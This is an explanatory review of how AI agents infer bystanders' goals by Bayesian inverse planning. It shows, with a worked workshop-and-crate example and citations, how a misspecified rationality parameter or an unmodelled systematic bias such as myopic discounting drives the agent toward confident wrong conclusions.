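# Misspecified rationality models in Bayesian inference of bystanders' goals

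## Inferring what bystanders want in order to protect their options

An AI agent usually has a user, who gives it tasks, and an operator, often a company, that runs it. A *bystander* is anyone else the agent's actions affect.

One proposal for avoiding harm to bystanders is for the agent to watch what they do, infer what they want, and leave open the options that those wants depend on. An *option* is an outcome or a course of action that a person can still reach. Because the agent cannot observe goals directly, its designers have to assume a rule by which a person's goals produce her actions, called the *rationality model*. Designers usually assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and that their mistakes are random. If real people act by a different rule, the model is *misspecified*, and the agent may protect unneeded options and close off ones that people need.

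### Assistants built for one person

This problem arises in practice because assistants that serve one person now operate in places that many people use. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants based on large language models. Such assistants typically arrange their information and authority around a primary user, which the reviewers call the single-user assumption. They use "non-user" for someone who never operates the assistant but is affected by its stored data, sensors or actions.

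Chen and colleagues extracted 118 distinct risks from the 58 studies, 18 of which arose in shared physical and social surroundings. The evidence is recent (38 of the studies date from 2026), and fairly little of it covers the harm at issue here. Most cases concern several people using one assistant, or people receiving its messages. Only 23 of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues coded are non-users, and the examples more often involve overheard speech and personal data than blocked doorways.

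A problem like the blocked doorway can also arise in an office. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures in simulated grid worlds how helping one person can reduce another's control. It also describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team without them. The assistant's task doesn't mention the team, and the assistant often has no information about what they were trying to do.

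### Side effects and the people who bear them

The lost meeting rooms are a *side effect*, a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of an agent that must carry a box across a room and breaks a vase on the way. Its instructions didn't mention the vase. Designers can add instructions about the vase and other side effects, but only those they have foreseen or already seen happen.

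Krakovna and colleagues proposed a general remedy, which gives the agent extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. They argued that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase, for example, rules out every later task that involves putting flowers in it. But if a person is eating, tasks that involve the food are about to become impossible, so the extra reward gives the agent a reason to take the food away. To prevent this, they added a *baseline*, a default course of events such as the agent doing nothing, and stopped rewarding the agent for preserving what would have disappeared by default.

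Those future tasks are still the agent's own. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shifts the concern to other people. It starts from a remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016): "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, a change is bad when it is bad for someone, so the agent has to consider what the people around it value.

In one of their experiments, two simulated agents each needed the same key to build a box. When the first agent gave no weight to the second's reward, it kept the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. When it gave a small weight to the second's reward, it put the key back on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33.

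In that experiment, however, the researchers supplied the second agent's reward. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how an agent would get realistic information about what others value. They suggest that it might come from watching the environment, among other sources, and warn that if the information is wrong, designers may believe an agent protects people when it does not. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, gives the example of a robot chef in a dormitory kitchen. The robot should not finish the milk if other students might need some, so it has to find out whether they might.

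Space and equipment are limited, so an agent that does anything at all will often have to take something from somebody. It therefore can't reliably avoid the question of who wants what by keeping every option open for everyone.

### A workshop and a crate

A small invented example makes the steps concrete. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and have no other standing.

A woman rents a place in a shared workshop, where a bench is one step from the door and a kiln is five. Another member has told a robot to bring in a crate. The robot can put it in front of the kiln, in front of the bench, or in a side room where it blocks neither. Using the side room takes extra work, which carries a penalty of 0.5 for the robot. The woman is a bystander because she did not ask for the crate and the robot does not take instructions from her.

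Researchers describe such situations with a few standard terms. A *state* is a full description of how things stand at one moment: where the woman is, where the crate is, whether the kiln is free. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as walking to the bench. A *reward function* represents her *goal* formally by assigning each outcome a number according to how much she wants it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes what she does without explaining why. The *action value*, written Q, is the total reward she can expect if she takes a given action now and follows her policy afterwards. Many models give later reward less weight than earlier reward.

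The robot considers two possible goals.

| | Bench (one step) | Kiln (five steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Kiln goal | 6 | 10 |
| Bench goal | 6 | 2 |

Walking carries no penalty in the example, and a reward counts the same however many steps come before it, so the action values at the door are the numbers in the table. The robot starts by giving each goal a probability of one half. It then watches for ten days, during which the woman uses the bench seven times and the kiln three times.

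### From behavior to a decision

The robot first needs to observe behavior that distinguishes the possible goals, and much behavior doesn't. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cooking, where someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter. A robot learns most at moments when different goals would lead to different next actions. In the workshop, the woman comes through the door under either goal, so the robot can begin to infer her goal only when it sees which way she turns.

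Next comes scoring. For each goal, the robot computes how probable the observed action would be if that goal were hers. This number is the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the probability that the goal had beforehand:

P(goal | behavior) = P(behavior | goal) × P(goal) ÷ [the same product, summed over all the goals]

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each goal given the observed behavior. Ghose and colleagues start with equal probabilities and update them after every action a person takes, using each posterior as the starting point for the next update.

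Suppose the robot's designers assume that the woman has a 0.8 probability of going to the place she values more. On the first day she uses the kiln. The likelihood is 0.8 under the kiln goal and 0.2 under the bench goal, so the posterior for the kiln goal is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8. If she uses the bench on the second day, the posterior returns to its starting value of 0.5.

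The robot uses the posterior to decide where to leave the crate. For each possible place, it estimates what the woman would lose under each goal, weights those losses by the posterior, and adds its own loss from leaving the crate there. It then chooses the place with the lowest total. The weighted sum of the woman's losses is an *option penalty*, which penalizes an agent for what others can no longer achieve, compared with a baseline.

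Versions of this chain already run on real machines. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tracks several people at once. In its grocery-store example, a person's possible goals are the locations of items on the shelves. The robot scores each movement against each goal with a Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. It updates a joint posterior over the person's goal and how closely she follows it, predicts where she will be, and plans a path with a heavy penalty for any position where the chance of collision reaches 10 percent. This protects her physical safety, and an error need not last long because her next few steps supply new evidence, whereas a crate stays where a robot leaves it.

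Household robots are closer to the workshop case. *HINT-Plan* (2026) describes one that carries out a user's instruction in a home while avoiding conflicts with a person there over the same object. The robot infers the person's intention as a hidden goal and plans around the actions she would take to reach it.

Language models can also do the scoring. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use one to propose what a person might want or believe and to estimate the probabilities that link those states of mind to actions. They call the general method Bayesian inverse planning, which assumes a model of how goals and beliefs produce behavior and uses it to infer the goals and beliefs from the behavior. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) treats the condition in which people have left a place as evidence of what they want there, so inference doesn't require watching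 them act.

### Where the rationality model enters

In the calculation above, the assumption about people is in the figures 0.8 and 0.2, which the designers based on their view of how a person with a given goal behaves, not on observation. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability and requires no assumption about people.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the link between a person's reward function and her policy a "planner", which covers everything about her rationality, including her biases. The probability of her behavior given her reward function is then an average over possible planners, so it is undefined until we specify how probable each planner is. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the same link a "behavioural model". Inverse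 reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behavior. Both "planner" and "behavioural model" mean the same as "rationality model".

How much a day's observation changes the probability of a goal depends on the rationality model. With the figures above, if the woman uses the bench one day, the probability of the kiln goal falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Now suppose the longer walk puts her off, so that she uses the kiln on only four days in ten if she has the kiln goal and on one day in ten if she has the bench goal. A day at the bench then has a likelihood of 0.6 under the kiln goal and 0.9 under the bench goal, so the same observation lowers the probability of the kiln goal only from 0.5 to 0.4.

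The robot may use the rationality model again when it estimates losses. How much the woman loses if the kiln is blocked depends on what she would do instead, and predicting that requires another assumption about how she acts on her goals.

Skalse and Abate regard some misspecification as unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. They ask how much it matters. Designers may be able to accept a slightly wrong model if it gives a slightly wrong reward function, but if a slight error can produce a large one, better models may never be good enough. Skalse and Abate also distinguish two uses of the inference. A machine that only has to imitate a person can use a false reward function as long as the imitation is right, but a machine that has to know what the person wants needs a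 correct one. An agent that protects a bystander's options has to know what the bystander wants.

In the workshop, how much a crate harms the woman depends on her goal. A crate in front of the kiln blocks the place she values most if she has the kiln goal. If she has the bench goal, it blocks a place worth 2 to her and leaves the one worth 6. A crate in front of the bench harms her more if she has the bench goal. Putting the crate in the side room does not harm her under either goal, but the robot incurs a guaranteed penalty of 0.5. Comparing these options requires the robot's penalties and the woman's rewards to share one scale, which is assumed here without argument. Alamdari and colleagues list comparisons of this kind among the unsolved difficulties of their own approach.

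To infer the woman's goal from the ten days of observation, the robot needs a model in which she sometimes goes to the place she values less. If it assumed that she always goes to the place she values more, the seven days at the bench would be impossible under the kiln goal and the three days at the kiln would be impossible under the bench goal, so Bayes' rule would give zero divided by zero. The robot might assume that she wants the bench and occasionally strays to the kiln, or that she wants the kiln and often stops at the first thing she reaches. It still has to decide which of these to assume and where to leave the crate.

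## The Boltzmann-rational model and its rationality parameter

The most common rationality model that allows the woman an occasional visit to the place she values less is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which gives every action some probability and gives better actions more:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) ÷ [the same term, summed over all available actions]

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Q is the action value under the goal being considered. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how strongly the person favors actions with higher value. At β = 0 every term equals 1, so she chooses uniformly at random. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and in the limit of infinite β she always takes it.

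Only differences between action values matter, because adding the same amount to every Q doesn't change the choice probabilities. In the workshop the difference is 4 under either goal (10 against 6, or 6 against 2), so the odds that the woman goes to the place she prefers are exp(4β) to 1. The probability of 0.8 used earlier corresponds to a β of about 0.35. If the two places differed in value by only 1, the same β would give her a 0.59 probability of going to the better one, so the model predicts more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

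### Origins in psychology, economics and machine learning

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight, and that a person picks it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Setting each weight to exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann formula.

Economists derived the same formula from random-utility theory, which assumes that a person always takes the option she values most, but that the analyst cannot observe part of that value and treats it as random. If the unobserved parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann, and a higher β means less unobserved variation. Daniel McFadden, who turned this theory into a practical statistical method, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

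On the economists' reading, the randomness stands for reasons that the observer can't see, so the woman's three days at the kiln need not be mistakes. She may have had pots to fire on those days. The formula gives the same probabilities either way.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the formula to infer a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. They described their version of β as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They also assumed that the expert follows a fixed policy, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of separate actions. In the same year, the cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe described goal inference as "inverse planning". Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, list a dozen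 works that arrived at the Boltzmann form for different reasons.

### How it differs from its neighbors

Assuming perfect optimality can lead an observer to different conclusions than letting β go to infinity in the Boltzmann model. As β rises, the ten days in the workshop become stronger evidence for the bench goal, but an observer who assumes perfect optimality from the start can conclude nothing from them.

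Maximum-entropy models, including *maximum causal entropy*, treat a person's whole course of action as noisy. Ramachandran and Amir's action value treats only the current choice as noisy, because it assumes that the person will act perfectly afterward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives a single distribution over a person's decisions from the principle of assuming nothing beyond what the observed behavior requires. The causal version extends this to settings where chance also affects what happens next.

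Maximum entropy differs in practice because it counts the number of good ways to continue. Suppose the workshop had two identical kilns side by side. Under Ramachandran and Amir's model, heading toward them would still be worth 10. A maximum-entropy model would count both kilns and double the odds that the woman heads toward them, whatever the value of β. With one choice a day and one kiln, the two models coincide. They also gave similar results on data about drivers' routes. The average match with the real routes was 78.79 percent for maximum entropy and 77.30 percent for the per-action model, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. The field uses these terms loosely. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, use the maximum-entropy form for demonstrations but call the person Boltzmann-rational.

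Researchers in *goal recognition*, a branch of automated planning, apply the same exponential to the costs of whole plans. A method that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2009 kept a goal only if some cheapest plan for it contained the observed actions, so one detour could eliminate every goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, relaxed this. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then:

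P(observed actions | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

In one example, a walker wanders across a grid toward one of six goals. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. After six steps, Δ is about 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, C is about 7.5 times as probable as A. The 2009 method would have ruled out all six goals by the end of the walk.

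This version counts only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If a goal has four plans of equal cost, one of which fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, whereas summing over all four would give one quarter. Ramírez and Geffner accepted this as an approximation, and it did little harm in their tests. Across six domains with simulated agents, their recognizer always had the hidden goal among its top-ranked goals when it used an optimal planner and was given at least half of the actions.

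The formula works less well when behavior is less orderly. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020) describes an agent that begins to walk in a loop, a case where this formula and two related ones all rank the goals counterintuitively. The approach is still used, though. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) represents a belief that someone is rational by giving shorter plans more weight.

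The main drawback of plan-cost methods for the workshop is that they treat a goal as a destination, so a walk that ends at the bench does not count as a plan for reaching the kiln. The robot could use such a method to infer where the woman is heading today, but not how much she values each place.

### The model in current systems

The formula is still standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the use of an off switch. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses it to infer which states language-model agents value. The formula also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering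 Rationality* that β is typically the same constant for all annotators and comparisons in this training.

Good results in this literature often come from tests on simulated people who follow the Boltzmann formula or something close to it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) treats a Boltzmann-based model as an approximate upper bound on the performance of neural networks that infer goals from movement. Given a full route, the Boltzmann model identified the goal 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.56 percent for one of the networks. But the simulated agents took near-shortest routes, as the Boltzmann likelihood assumes, and the networks were not given this information. In *MindZero* (2026), the simulated person follows a Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 0.01 (β = 100), plus a 15 percent chance of a random action during evaluation. These tests show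 that the inference works when its assumption roughly holds, but they provide little evidence about how well it works for people who don't fit that assumption.

Evidence from real people is rarer. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which they could search for themselves or watch another player who knew where things were. A model that inferred the other player's goal with a Boltzmann policy predicted how long people would watch, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports the formula as part of an account of how people interpret others. The other player was a computer character, so the experiment did not test whether people with a given goal act as the formula predicts.

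Some designers now use a language model to judge how well an action fits each goal, which avoids computing the best policy for every goal. Zhang and colleagues do this, and so does *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), where the language model generates plausible actions for each goal and compares them with what the person did. The system still relies on a rationality model, but that model is implicit in the language model's judgments and has no β that a designer could inspect.

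### Ten days in the workshop

With the action values from the table of goals, a visit to the bench has probability exp(6β) ÷ (exp(6β) + exp(2β)) under the bench goal and exp(6β) ÷ (exp(6β) + exp(10β)) under the kiln goal. The ratio of the first to the second is exp(4β), so each bench visit multiplies the odds for the bench goal by exp(4β), and each kiln visit divides them by the same factor. Over the ten days, there are seven bench visits and three kiln visits, a difference of four, so the odds are multiplied by exp(16β).

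| β | Probability that she goes to the place she prefers | Odds for the bench goal after one bench visit | Odds for the bench goal after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 55 to 1 | 8.9 million to 1 |

The woman's behavior is the same in every row, but the robot still gives the kiln goal about one chance in six with β = 0.1 and practically rules it out with β = 1. The odds grow so fast partly because the robot treats each day as independent evidence. If a single cause explained all seven bench visits, such as a kiln that was out of order that week, multiplying the daily likelihoods would count that cause seven times.

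Suppose the woman has the kiln goal and a β of 0.1. She would then go to the bench on an average of four days in ten, and by chance she would go there at least seven times in about one of every eighteen ten-day periods. After exactly seven visits, a robot with the correct β would favor the wrong goal by 5 to 1, while a robot that assumed β = 1 would favor it by 8.9 million to 1. Four more kiln visits would bring either robot back to even odds, but the robot may have put the crate down by then.

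### β and the scale of the rewards

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the action values. If every reward were twice as large and β half as large, the woman would behave exactly the same, so observing her choices could not distinguish the two cases. Economists deal with this routinely. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, notes that choice data identify only the product of the scale parameter and the taste coefficients, and that analysts commonly set the scale to 1. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a procedure that first estimates the product, then divides it by β, which must be estimated separately.

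How much a wrong β matters depends on whether the scale of the rewards is fixed. Suppose the robot has no list of goals and estimates how much more the woman values the bench than the kiln. She chose the bench seven times in ten, so the best fit for β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The robot therefore estimates the difference as 0.85 if it assumes β = 1, and as 8.5 if it assumes β = 0.1. Both estimates rank the bench first. Ramachandran and Amir point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate have proved a theorem on robustness to a wrong β.

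That is enough for a robot that only has to imitate the woman or plan on her behalf. The robot with the crate has to compare her loss with its own penalty of 0.5 for using the side room, so it needs the size of the difference as well as its direction. If it assumed β = 2, it would estimate the difference at 0.42 and conclude that blocking the bench does less harm than the extra work.

A fixed list of goals also fixes the scale of the rewards. Because the list sets the difference in reward at 4, the robot cannot compensate for an error in β by inferring larger or smaller rewards, and the error changes its confidence instead. A prior that makes some reward sizes more plausible than others has a weaker effect of the same kind. If the woman really is Boltzmann-rational, enough data will eventually point to the right goal whatever positive β the robot assumes, because she goes to the place she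 prefers more often than not. An error in β is therefore most dangerous when the robot has made few observations.

### Overestimating and fitting β

Many systems leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of evidence. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters by simulating people who gave a robot information about a reward function in small grid worlds. The simulated people demonstrated a path, compared two paths, or stopped the robot partway. The robot considered 1,000 possible reward functions.

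In a calibration phase, the person gave feedback five times on each of four reward functions that the robot already knew, and the robot chose the β that best fitted this feedback. The person then gave feedback five times on a reward function that the robot didn't know. The researchers measured *regret*, the true reward lost when the robot acts on its average estimate. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

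Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A high β concentrates the posterior on a few reward functions. When the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as β rises. In the workshop, a woman whose goal is the kiln goes to the bench with a probability below exp(−4β), which is about 0.02 at β = 1.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe when the person is optimal, because the true reward function then remains a best fit at any β. The proof drops the sum in the formula's denominator, but that sum differs between reward functions, so the result doesn't hold for every list of candidates. For example, if the robot's list included a goal that valued the kiln at 20, a visit to the kiln would fit that goal better than the true one. The simulations support their advice to err on the low side better than the proof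 does.

When the simulated people had systematic biases, fitting β reduced regret for those who neglected the future and those who attended mainly to the most intense moments. It did not help with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, the robot often did much worse than one with an exact model of the bias.

The best value of β also depends on the kind of feedback, since comparing two paths can be much easier than demonstrating one. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Using the correct values when choosing questions made a large difference, because a default of 1 understates how reliable comparisons are. When β is low, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even if β is the same for all kinds of feedback. A noisy person choosing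 among all possible paths often picks one that reveals little, whereas the robot can design a comparison in which either answer is useful.

A study with seven people gave similar results. For each of five reward functions, each person gave five demonstrations, using deliberately slippery controls, and answered five comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the robot chose its own questions. The sample is very small, and the method requires each person to pursue a goal the robot already knows. A bystander has not agreed to do that, so a robot would have to estimate her β from the same behavior it uses to infer her goal.

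Later work mostly supports the advice to guess low. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of four true and four assumed values of β in grid worlds, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, their method did best when the assumed value was below the expert's true one. With more, performance depended more on how closely the two values matched. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that its method remained stable when random amounts of up to 3 were added to the assumed values. Those errors affected only which questions the method chose and whom it asked, so the result doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues on how to interpret the answers. Good estimates of β for real people are still scarce, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) calls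 for studies with human subjects to set the values for each type of feedback.

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each answer. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the method lowers β toward zero as that probability rises. In a test on data where three quarters of the labels favored the biased answer, a model trained with this adjustment chose unbiased answers more often than one trained without it. The method depends on the language model recognizing bias, which is easier in a textbook fallacy than in a bystander's walk to a bench.

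Lowering β weakens the evidence but cannot reverse it. At any positive β, seven bench visits and three kiln visits favor the bench goal, and at β = 0 they favor neither. If the woman has the kiln goal but tends to stop at the first thing she reaches, the robot will not infer the right goal from these ten days at any value of β.

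## Systematic biases and the false goals they suggest

A habit of stopping at the first thing one reaches is a *systematic bias*, a departure from the best choice that recurs in one direction. Unlike noise, a bias does not average out over time. If the woman has the kiln goal but is biased strongly enough toward whatever is near, she will spend more days at the bench than at the kiln, however long the robot watches.

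Suppose she has the kiln goal but discounts by 0.8 per step, so that every step of the walk multiplies the appeal of a place by 0.8. From the door, the bench feels worth 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the kiln feels worth 10 × 0.8⁵, or about 3.28. The discount affects her choice at the door and leaves her goal as it was, since a day at the kiln would still be worth 10 to her. (One could argue that impatience is part of what she wants. The example counts it as a mistake.)

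With β = 0.5, she goes to the bench on 68 percent of days, so seven visits in ten days is about what we would expect. After those ten days, a robot that has the right β but leaves out the discount gives the kiln goal, her true goal, a probability of 0.0003. If its model includes the discount, the probability is 0.78. That model predicts that she will go to the bench on 68 percent of days if her goal is the kiln and on 89 percent if her goal is the bench. Seven bench visits fit either goal fairly well, but three kiln visits are more than expected under the bench goal.

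### Why more data does not help

One might hope that a longer record would correct the robot, but it makes the error worse. To see why, we need a measure of how badly a set of predictions fits what really happens. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If P(y) is the real probability of an outcome y and Q(y) is the predicted one, then:

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes of P(y) × log(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

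The divergence is zero when the predictions match reality and very large when a model assigns almost no probability to something that happens often.

In the workshop, the real frequencies are 68 percent for the bench and 32 percent for the kiln. If the robot's model omits the discount, it predicts 88 and 12 percent under the bench goal, and 12 and 88 percent under the kiln goal. Both predictions are wrong, but the bench goal's is closer to the real frequencies, with a divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.86 for the kiln goal's. The difference is 0.73, and each day adds that much on average to the logarithm of the odds for the bench goal, which is false. Those odds roughly double every day and reach about 3 billion to 1 after a typical month. With the discount in its model, the robot would favor the true goal by nearly 100 to 1 after the same month.

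Lecture notes from Stanford University give the reasoning behind this. The average log-likelihood of a hypothesis equals a term that depends only on the real process, minus the KL divergence between that process and the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the smallest divergence therefore has the highest average log-likelihood. Log-likelihoods add up from day to day, so its lead keeps growing and eventually outweighs the prior, whose contribution is fixed.

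A Bayesian posterior converges on the true value when the model is correct. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under a wrong model the posterior is still confined in the long run to a particular set of values, which depends on the model, the prior and the real process. Later work identifies this set as the values with the smallest KL divergence. Halbert White established the corresponding result for maximum-likelihood estimation in 1982, as *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) notes. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to models with no fixed number of parameters and showed how fast the posterior converges.

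The set can contain more than one value, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one. This would happen in the workshop if the woman's discount were about 0.88 per step. The bench and the kiln would then appeal to her equally, she would visit each half the time, and both goals would fit her behavior equally badly. The robot's log odds would wander by chance, so the robot would be nearly certain of one goal at some times and of the other goal at other times.

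The bias also starts to matter in the long run at 0.88. A woman who discounts by 0.9 per step still goes to the kiln on 56 percent of days, so the robot's model of her is wrong, but with enough data the robot infers the right goal. In a more general example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a statistician who fits a curve and wrongly assumes normally distributed errors will still recover the right curve, provided the errors average out. Misspecification is harmless in this way when the closest hypothesis in the model is right about the quantity of interest. This is often true of a Boltzmann model with the wrong amount of noise, but not of one that omits a strong bias.

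*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts a wrong likelihood with a bad prior. More observations reduce the prior's influence, but they generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood, which in the robot's case comes from the rationality model. The width of the posterior also stops being a reliable guide to how far off the estimate may be. Some of the methods Jewson reviews raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the posterior less confident. In the workshop, this has the same effect as assuming a lower β, so it cannot make the evidence favor a different goal.

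These results assume that the observer's own actions do not affect the data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states Berk's theorem for that case. When the learner's actions do affect the data, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* shows that the hypotheses that survive are those that fit best given how often the learner has taken each action. The robot's actions would affect the data as soon as it put down the crate. If the crate blocks the kiln, the woman can use only the bench, whatever she wants. Her choice is then certain under both goals, so observing it does not change the posterior.

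### Biases as changes to one equation

Discounting is only one of many biases that could mislead the robot. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, organized a number of them by starting from the equation that defines perfect planning and changing one part at a time. This is the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

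V(s) is the value of state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to state s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state is what the best available action yields on average, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.

| Part changed | Bias | How the person plans |
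|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Favors better actions without always taking the best; β sets the degree |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to a power n and rescales, so a high n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Rewards | Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than proportionally, and multiplies losses by a factor c |
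| The sum over time | Extremal | Attends to the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | Uses a γ that is too low |
| Discounting | Myopic value iteration | Plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The woman in the workshop has a myopic discount, because she uses a γ of 0.8 where the example's true value is 1. Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength, so Chan and colleagues could vary the type of bias and its strength separately. They acknowledge that people have far more biases. The scheme also leaves out some common mistakes, because it assumes that a person knows which state she is in and keeps the same goal throughout.

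### Testing the wrong model

Chan and colleagues simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a volunteer or independently observe what the volunteer wants. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, in which every action led by chance to one of two next states. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible levels, which made 64 possible reward settings. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and computed an exact posterior over the 64 settings. They scored the posterior by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true setting. A lower log loss is better, and a confident error makes it very high.

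They then compared an observer that knew the person's bias with one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption hurt inference much more than any difference between the biases did, and could leave the observer worse off than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. In the workshop, for example, the robot's log loss is 0.69 before it sees anything. After ten days, it is 0.24 with the correct model and 8.0 with the undiscounted one.

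Part of the damage in Chan and colleagues' comparison may come from setting β to 10, which makes an observer very confident. Ghosal and colleagues later found that overestimating β harms inference even without a bias. A lower default would probably have done less damage but would not have removed the problem. In the workshop, an undiscounted model with β = 0.1 has a log loss of 1.78 after ten days, which is still worse than the prior.

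The same mechanism appears in a 5-by-5 grid world, where a simulated person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she never considers a farther one. A Boltzmann observer assumes she weighed both and infers that the nearer reward cannot be worth much less than the farther one.

But a roughly correct model may be enough. Chan and colleagues gave the observer the correct type of bias with the wrong strength, and in many cases it still did much better than the Boltzmann observer. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of shortsightedness, either a low discount factor for a person who planned a fixed number of steps ahead or the reverse.

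The workshop example gives similar results. If the robot assumes a discount of 0.7 per step when the true discount is 0.8, it gives the kiln goal a probability of 0.71 after the ten days. If it assumes 0.9, it gives 0.49, which is no better than the prior but much better than 0.0003. More data would help in that case, because the kiln goal has a slightly smaller divergence and its probability would slowly rise.

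These results are encouraging for designers who know which biases to expect. But they come from simulations of one bias at a time, and real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues also report the comparisons between right and wrong models mainly as plots, so the size of the benefit is hard to apply to other settings.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Contrary to their expectations, Chan and colleagues found that almost every bias, at some strength, made behavior more informative than perfect rationality did, provided the observer modeled the bias correctly. The only exception in the random environments was prospect bias. With 30 steps of behavior, strong optimism gave the best results, followed by a distorted sense of control and then Boltzmann noise.

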